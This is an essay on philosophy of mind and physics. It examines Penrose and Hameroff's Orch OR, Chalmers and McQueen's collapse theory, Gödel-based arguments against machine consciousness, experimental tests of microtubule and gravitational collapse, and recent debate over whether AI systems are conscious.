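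The comparison with Newton makes current psychophysical laws look stronger than they are. Newton's law of gravitation gave exact predictions for apples and planets, but Chalmers says it may be hard to find a theory of consciousness that gets even the simplest familiar cases right.

Chalmers's standard of simplicity also counts against one version of Orch OR. He says a law such as "certain oscillations yield consciousness" would be too complex to be basic. A law that every gravitational collapse comes with some experience might be simple enough, but Hameroff and Penrose would have to derive the restriction to orchestrated collapses in microtubules from something simpler.

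Chalmers claims that basic laws linking brains to experience would explain why there is an explanatory gap. Basic laws could have been different, so if one of them makes this link, nobody should expect to deduce experience from physics alone. Even the right laws would not close the gap, because adding a law does not change the physical description.

A quantum theory with a good psychophysical law could therefore solve the hard problem as Chalmers understands it and still leave the gap open, as his own theory would. Once a quantum theorist stops promising to derive consciousness from physics, the open gap is no reason to prefer another theory that also relies on basic laws. The choice between them has to depend on how simple the laws are and how well they fit what people experience.

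### A precise theory of collapse by consciousness

Chalmers later helped build a quantum theory himself. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) try to make precise the idea that consciousness causes collapse. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and they say they are not trying to solve the hard problem. Their theory reverses the order in Orch OR, where collapse brings about consciousness, and it does not require long-lasting quantum coherence in the brain.

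In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two places, a and b, and a detector registers it. The detector then enters a superposition too. When someone looks at the detector, their eye and the early stages of their visual processing also enter a superposition. The next step would be a superposition of seeing a and seeing b. The theory rules this out, so the whole chain collapses to one result, with the usual quantum probabilities.

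This version fails because of the Zeno effect. The Schrödinger equation changes states gradually, so a brain that is waking up has to pass through superpositions of "unconscious" and "conscious" in which the conscious part is tiny at first. If these collapse immediately, they almost always collapse back to "unconscious". Over a short time δ, the chance of a change is roughly kδ², where k is a constant. If a period t contains n evenly spaced collapses, the total chance is roughly

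n × k(t/n)² = kt²/n

This approaches zero as n grows. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, nobody would ever wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in the universe.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which the parts of a superposition gain and lose weight at random until one has all of it. Pearle compared this to two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses. The first gambler wins all the money 60 per cent of the time. Likewise, the initial weight of each part of a superposition gives the probability that it will be the outcome.

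The theory also needs a physical criterion for consciousness, which Chalmers had found missing in Stapp's account. Chalmers and McQueen take one from integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures how far the causal powers of the whole exceed those of its parts. A system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any system inside it or any larger system it belongs to.

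In Chalmers and McQueen's theory, collapse is triggered by a superposition of different "Q-shapes" rather than different values of Φ. A Q-shape is a mathematical object that represents how information is integrated across a system's parts. Φ can't be the trigger because different experiences may have the same Φ. Suppose someone in a dark room looks at a screen that is in a superposition of green and blue. The two experiences may well have the same Φ, in which case nothing would collapse and the person would stay in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. Q-shapes can differ even when Φ is the same. For example, two units that swap states at every step have Φ = 1 both when one is on and when neither is, but their Q-shapes differ in the two cases. The further apart the superposed Q-shapes are, the faster the collapse.

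Okon and Sebastián built on an early draft of this work in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), keeping Φ as the trigger. According to Chalmers and McQueen, Okon and Sebastián reply that interactions with the environment make superpositions of different experiences with equal Φ extremely unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen think the coloured screen is a clear case of such a superposition.

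Physicists can use the criterion to decide where to look for consciousness, but it does not explain why a Q-shape should come with experience. A dualist can treat the connection as a psychophysical law and a materialist can treat it as an identity, so the theory leaves the hard problem unsolved. The theory also implies that people would often be in small superpositions of experiences, and it is unclear what that would be like. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that such states might have a character that people cannot notice or report, and they admit that this is a significant weakness. The superpositions would have to last long enough to keep the Zeno problem from returning, but end soon enough for observers to see definite results.

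### How experiments could test the theory

Chalmers had raised the possibility of such tests in a footnote in 1997. Different criteria for collapse have slightly different observable consequences, so if consciousness causes collapse, physicists could in principle find out which systems are conscious.

Chalmers and McQueen propose starting with a quantum computer. Physicists would put a two-unit system into a superposition of different Q-shapes and look for interference, which disappears when a superposition collapses. Finding interference would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and rapid collapse. In 2016, physicists had already built a quantum gate that was in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone. But the bits did not feed back into each other, so their Φ was probably zero and the result did not test the theory.

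Chalmers and McQueen expect such experiments to rule out the simple version of their theory. Its defenders could respond by requiring a higher Φ for consciousness, positing a slower collapse or choosing another theory of consciousness. A negative result in a small system would therefore be weak evidence against the general idea that consciousness causes collapse.

A more decisive experiment would isolate a person and try to produce interference between two of their conscious states. Chalmers and McQueen call this far-fetched, and it may never be possible. Interference would count strongly against the idea that consciousness causes collapse. A lack of interference would be evidence that something about humans causes collapse, but the cause might be the Q-shape rather than the experience that accompanies it.

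A world of quantum zombies would give the same results in all of these experiments. Chalmers and McQueen accept this and give philosophical reasons for making consciousness the cause of collapse. They argue that if consciousness is a fundamental property, it is a more natural subject for a fundamental law than a complicated physical structure. Causing collapse would also give consciousness the influence on behaviour that people ordinarily think it has.

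## What the objection implies for the claim that machines cannot be conscious

Penrose denies that computers can be conscious, but he does not say the same of all machines. In an interview in Patel's *The ascendancy of man* (1995), he allowed that people might one day build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps not even a biological one, but said that "it certainly is not going to be via computing". His reasoning runs as follows:

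1. Mathematicians can see truths that lie beyond any algorithm they could know to be reliable, so mathematical understanding is not computation.
2. Understanding happens in the brain, so something physical in the brain is non-computable.
3. The established laws of physics are computable, so the non-computable process must lie where those laws are incomplete, which Penrose thinks is collapse.
4. Understanding requires consciousness, and all consciousness depends on this same physics. Computers therefore have neither.

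Even if understanding requires consciousness, a computer without understanding might still be conscious in some other way. The claim that machines cannot be conscious therefore also needs the premise that the rest of consciousness is non-computable. Penrose (1996) admits that his argument for non-computability covers only understanding, and that extending it to the rest of consciousness is his opinion.

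### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence G(F) that F cannot prove. Anyone who knows that F is consistent therefore knows something that F cannot prove.

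In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers grants that human reasoning is fundamentally sound. But if some sound system F captures it, the theorem implies only that people cannot establish F's soundness by their own reasoning. That would not be surprising, because F might be as complicated as a brain.

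Penrose had already argued that people could check F's axioms and rules one by one. Chalmers objects that F might be a neural network or a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert such a system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to assess as the original system.

Penrose accepts that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible but calls it far-fetched. It would have to settle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and nothing in the lives of our remote ancestors selected for that ability. This is a reasonable doubt about how such an algorithm could have evolved, but it is much weaker than a proof that the mind is not an algorithm.

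### Whether mathematicians can know that they are sound

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most reviewers missed and that Chalmers takes more seriously. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or in short, that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by supposing that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove anything I can work out from that supposition. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

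Chalmers thinks the mistake is the assumption that I know I am sound. Adapting a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, he derives a contradiction from that assumption without supposing that the mind is computational. Let B(A) mean "I believe A", and suppose a reasoner can do the following:

- whenever it can assert A, it can also assert B(A)
- it knows that it draws simple logical consequences from its beliefs
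- it knows that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A
- it asserts that it does not believe anything false of the form "0 = 1", that is, ¬B(false)

Basic arithmetic is enough to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to ¬B(G), or "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it does not. So it can prove that believing G would make it inconsistent. Since it asserts that it is consistent, it concludes ¬B(G), which is equivalent to G. But once it asserts G, it can also assert B(G), which contradicts ¬B(G).

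Penrose answers that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner may make assertions of any kind. He restricts the argument to "P-sentences", which state that a particular computation never halts. Fermat's last theorem is an example, because it is true if and only if a program that searches for counterexamples runs forever. Chalmers's G is not a P-sentence. Penrose then imagines an oracle that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. It can consistently believe in its own soundness, as long as it keeps that belief out of its official output.

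The reply shows that the assumption need not lead to a contradiction. But the oracle is non-computable by design, and its example does not show that human mathematicians resemble it. Penrose still needs them to know, beyond any doubt, that their methods never go wrong about P-sentences. Someone who thinks the mind is computational can answer that mathematicians rightly trust their methods without being that certain.

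### From ability to experience and back

Chalmers argues that even if Penrose is right about mathematics, there are still three separate questions about what it takes to simulate a person's behaviour, to produce experience, and to explain experience. He holds that computation is enough for the first two, but that not even physics is enough to explain experience. Penrose holds that all three require non-computable physics.

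This distinction means that a machine's lack of an ability does not show that it lacks experience. A newborn baby cannot follow Gödel's theorem, yet few people conclude that it feels nothing. A computer that could never match human mathematicians might likewise have experiences. The reverse inference, from ability to experience, also fails because, as Chalmers argued in 1995 about non-algorithmic thought, performing a function leaves open whether any experience comes with it.

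Penrose replies that these distinctions matter more to philosophers than to scientists. A scientist, he argues, relies on outward observation and would suspect a system of being conscious if it reproduced the outward effects of consciousness. Evidence could therefore challenge Penrose's view but not Chalmers's, because a computer that showed every outward sign of understanding would, by Penrose's standard, be a candidate for consciousness.

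Such evidence has grown quickly. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming wrote in *Unconscious by default?* (December 2026) that AI had brought "staggering advances in mathematics" within a few weeks, and that AI models had developed capacities that people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years earlier.

These advances count against some of what Penrose expected. He told Patel it was wrong to think that artificial neural networks, with enough training, would develop qualities that look like human understanding. But making major advances in mathematics looks a lot like understanding. The advances also weaken his claim that nobody could plausibly build an algorithm with deep mathematical abilities.

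Advances in AI theorem proving do not refute the argument from Gödel, which concerns everything that mathematicians could in principle come to know. Penrose never denied that a program listing every valid proof in a formal system would eventually reach any proof an AI model finds in that system. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, made the related point that Gödel's theorem cannot rule out that a computer could imitate Penrose's behaviour. A computer could print any finite record of what a mathematician writes, so no list of machine proofs or failures could settle whether the argument is correct.

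The advances also do not show that an AI model experiences anything while it does mathematics. Penrose could say that such a model computes without understanding, but he would then have to give up the scientist's standard he used to judge Chalmers's distinctions unimportant.

### A law that ties experience to collapse

Orch OR offers another reason to deny that computers are conscious. If it is a basic law that conscious experience accompanies orchestrated collapses and nothing else, a system without such collapses is not conscious, however well it does mathematics. Chalmers's objection does not refute this law, but Hameroff and Penrose assume it rather than derive it, so anyone who doubts that computers lack consciousness can equally doubt the law.

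Even on this view, an ordinary computer has some trace of experience. Hameroff and Penrose's *Consciousness in the universe* (2014) proposes that every objective reduction comes with a tiny element of "proto-consciousness", and that these reductions occur throughout the physical world, including inside silicon chips. But the computer lacks orchestration, which requires an isolated superposition that carries organised information and takes part in a computation.

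These conditions do not mention living cells. In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, Hameroff (1998) considers whether technology could meet them. The quantum computers engineers had in mind used ions, electrons or other small entities, which have too little mass to collapse by themselves in a useful time. Hameroff estimates that a device would need nanograms of material in superposition. He calls this formidable but possible, and writes that it "may hold the only promise for conscious computers".

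His estimate fits the rest of the theory. A tubulin molecule weighs about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams, so the 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a 25-millisecond event weigh almost 4 nanograms. Under Orch OR, a conscious machine would need to put roughly that much matter into a superposition and use it for computation. The theory therefore rules out conscious software on conventional hardware, but it also describes what engineers would have to build to make a conscious machine.

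### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers proposes a rival law, the principle of organizational invariance, under which systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. A silicon system with the same pattern of causal interactions as a conscious brain would therefore be conscious too.

In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain has no experience, then experience either vanished suddenly when one neuron was replaced or faded along the way. A sudden loss would be strange, because one neuron makes so little difference. If experience faded, the person would at some stage have only a dim experience of red while sincerely insisting that it was as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational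 person with nothing functionally wrong could be so mistaken, and concludes that the experience would stay the same.

In the companion "dancing qualia" argument, a switch moves control back and forth between a piece of brain and its silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience would flip between, say, red and blue without the person noticing.

Chalmers requires the duplicate to reproduce the mechanisms behind the person's dispositions to behave, including the disposition to make claims about experience. It must also be possible to get from the brain to the duplicate through small changes. The arguments do not cover systems that match a brain only roughly. A language model that talks like a person is not a duplicate in this sense, so organizational invariance does not imply that it is conscious.

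Chalmers expects that if surgeons ever carried out such replacements, few people would doubt the principle for long, because the patients would say that nothing had changed. But the chips preserve whatever produces speech, so the patients would say this whether or not their experience had faded.

Orch OR predicts the fading that Chalmers finds implausible, provided chips can do the work of neurons. If chips replaced half of the neurons involved in 25-millisecond events, the remaining tubulins would need 50 milliseconds to collapse. The person would then have 20 conscious events a second instead of 40, perhaps less intense ones, but would go on talking as before.

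Penrose avoids this result by denying that chips could do the job of neurons. In his review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, he finds the argument about neurons and chips persuasive. But he rejects Chalmers's further conclusion that John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person follows rules for manipulating symbols, could experience red. Both conclusions assume that something else can do a neuron's job, so Penrose rejects that assumption.

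The disagreement is therefore about physics. In a footnote to his 1997 reply, Chalmers says that if the laws of physics are computable, a neuron's behaviour is computable too, and he bets that artificial neurons will eventually exist. He adds that if they are impossible, his principle of organizational invariance applies to fewer systems. That principle and Orch OR could then both be true, because nothing without the right collapses would duplicate a brain.

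This gives non-computability a second role in Penrose's theory. If collapses followed the usual quantum probabilities, a chip with a source of random numbers could in principle replace them, and the fading argument would apply. Hameroff and Penrose need the outcomes to be non-computable to rule out such a chip, and their main reason for thinking they are is the argument from Gödel.

The explanatory gap gives no reason to prefer a law tying experience to functional organization over one tying it to orchestrated collapse. We can imagine an orchestrated collapse without experience as easily as a silicon duplicate without it. Neither law is simple enough to be basic. Chalmers says that organizational invariance should follow from something more fundamental, possibly a law about information, though he admits this idea is speculative.

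### Testing the physics

The physical half of Orch OR can be tested, including whether microtubules matter for consciousness at all. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan and colleagues injected male rats with either an inactive solution or epothilone B, a drug that reaches the brain and stabilises microtubules. They then had the rats breathe 4 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and timed how long each took to lose the reflex of turning itself upright. The rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect (1.9 standard deviations).

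The result suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. It does not show that quantum states are involved, because microtubules also carry cargo and support synapses in ways that need no quantum coherence. The reflex is also only an outward sign of consciousness.

Other researchers have looked for quantum effects in microtubules directly. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra and colleagues excited microtubules with ultraviolet light and found that the energy spread about 6.6 nanometres, further than standard theory predicted. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate reduced the spread. This suggests a link with anaesthesia, but the distance is shorter than a single tubulin, which is 8 nanometres long, and Orch OR needs coherence across thousands of neurons.

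Coherence also has to last for the whole event, but the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would survive for only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and Penrose object that he assumed far too large a separation between the superposed states, and cite a recalculation that gives 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds or more. Even a millisecond is 25 times too short for a 25-millisecond event.

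In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose suggest a way around this. Two quantum oscillations at slightly different frequencies produce a slower "beat", as two nearly identical musical notes do. Oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second, so coherence might need to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds. But shortening the time from 25 milliseconds to 10⁻⁸ seconds multiplies the number of tubulins needed in the superposition by 2.5 million, to 5 × 10¹⁶. If each neuron contributes a million, as in the earlier estimates, that is half of the neurons in the brain. Hameroff and Penrose put the figure at one per cent, which requires each neuron to contribute far more.

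Physicists have also tested whether gravity causes collapse. In a model by Lajos Diósi that uses nearly the same formula as Penrose's, collapse jostles charged particles at random and makes them emit faint radiation. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead blocks most cosmic rays, and found no sign of it. The model can still be correct only if the mass of each nucleus is smeared over at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about ten times what the simplest version predicts. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, which runs a dark-matter detector in the same laboratory, tightened the limit about fivefold.

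These limits count against the numbers used in Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose calculate the gravitational energy of tubulin from carbon nuclei about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in size. If the mass is spread over a distance 20,000 times as large, each tubulin contributes far less energy, and a conscious event needs many more tubulins or much more time. Penrose can reply that he has proposed only a formula for how long superpositions last, and that the prediction of radiation comes from Diósi's account of the process.

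A more direct test would be to put a crystal about 10 micrometres across into a superposition of two positions, separated by the width of an atomic nucleus, and see whether it collapses within seconds or minutes. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose thought this was close to the limits of existing technology. If the crystal collapsed within that time, Penrose would be right that gravity causes collapse. The crystal would weigh a few nanograms, about as much as the tubulins in a conscious event, but it would not count as conscious under their theory because its collapse would not be orchestrated.

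If all these experiments supported Orch OR, and anaesthetics worked by preventing orchestrated collapses, researchers would know a great deal about what keeps people conscious. They would still not know whether the collapses matter in themselves or because they help maintain the brain's functional organization. In people, the collapses and the organization would always occur together, so experiments on people could not show whether a machine with the organization but not the collapses would be conscious.

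### Recent views on AI consciousness

Penrose still believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. He explains why in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the institute posted in November 2026.

In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers thought it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, but said that people should take seriously the possibility that their successors would be. The main obstacles he saw were organizational, such as the lack of a global workspace and of unified agency, and engineers can address these without any new physics.

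Many people who doubt that AI is conscious do not appeal to quantum mechanics. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On Tononi's integrated information theory, a conventional computer could simulate a brain perfectly and have almost no consciousness, because Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, depends on the machine's physical circuits, not its program. So even if experiments refuted Orch OR, organizational invariance would still have serious rivals.

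Opinion remains widely divided. The philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the idea of conscious chatbots (Sandle 2026, *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*), while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's systems are already conscious (Osmar 2026, *I Believe They're Already Conscious*). Fleming doubts sweeping statements on both sides. He thinks the recent advances in mathematics are a reason to study AI systems with the methods of psychology, which does not require deciding whether they have experiences.

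In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) set the hard problem aside to try to make the question tractable. They grant that experience depends on how a system is organised and ask how fine-grained that organisation must be. Their five levels run from outward behaviour, through computation and internal causal structure, to the whole organism and its relations with its environment. Penrose could accept their starting point, since he thinks nothing could be organised like a brain without the right quantum collapses. He would disagree with Chalmers about whether a computer can reach the level that matters.
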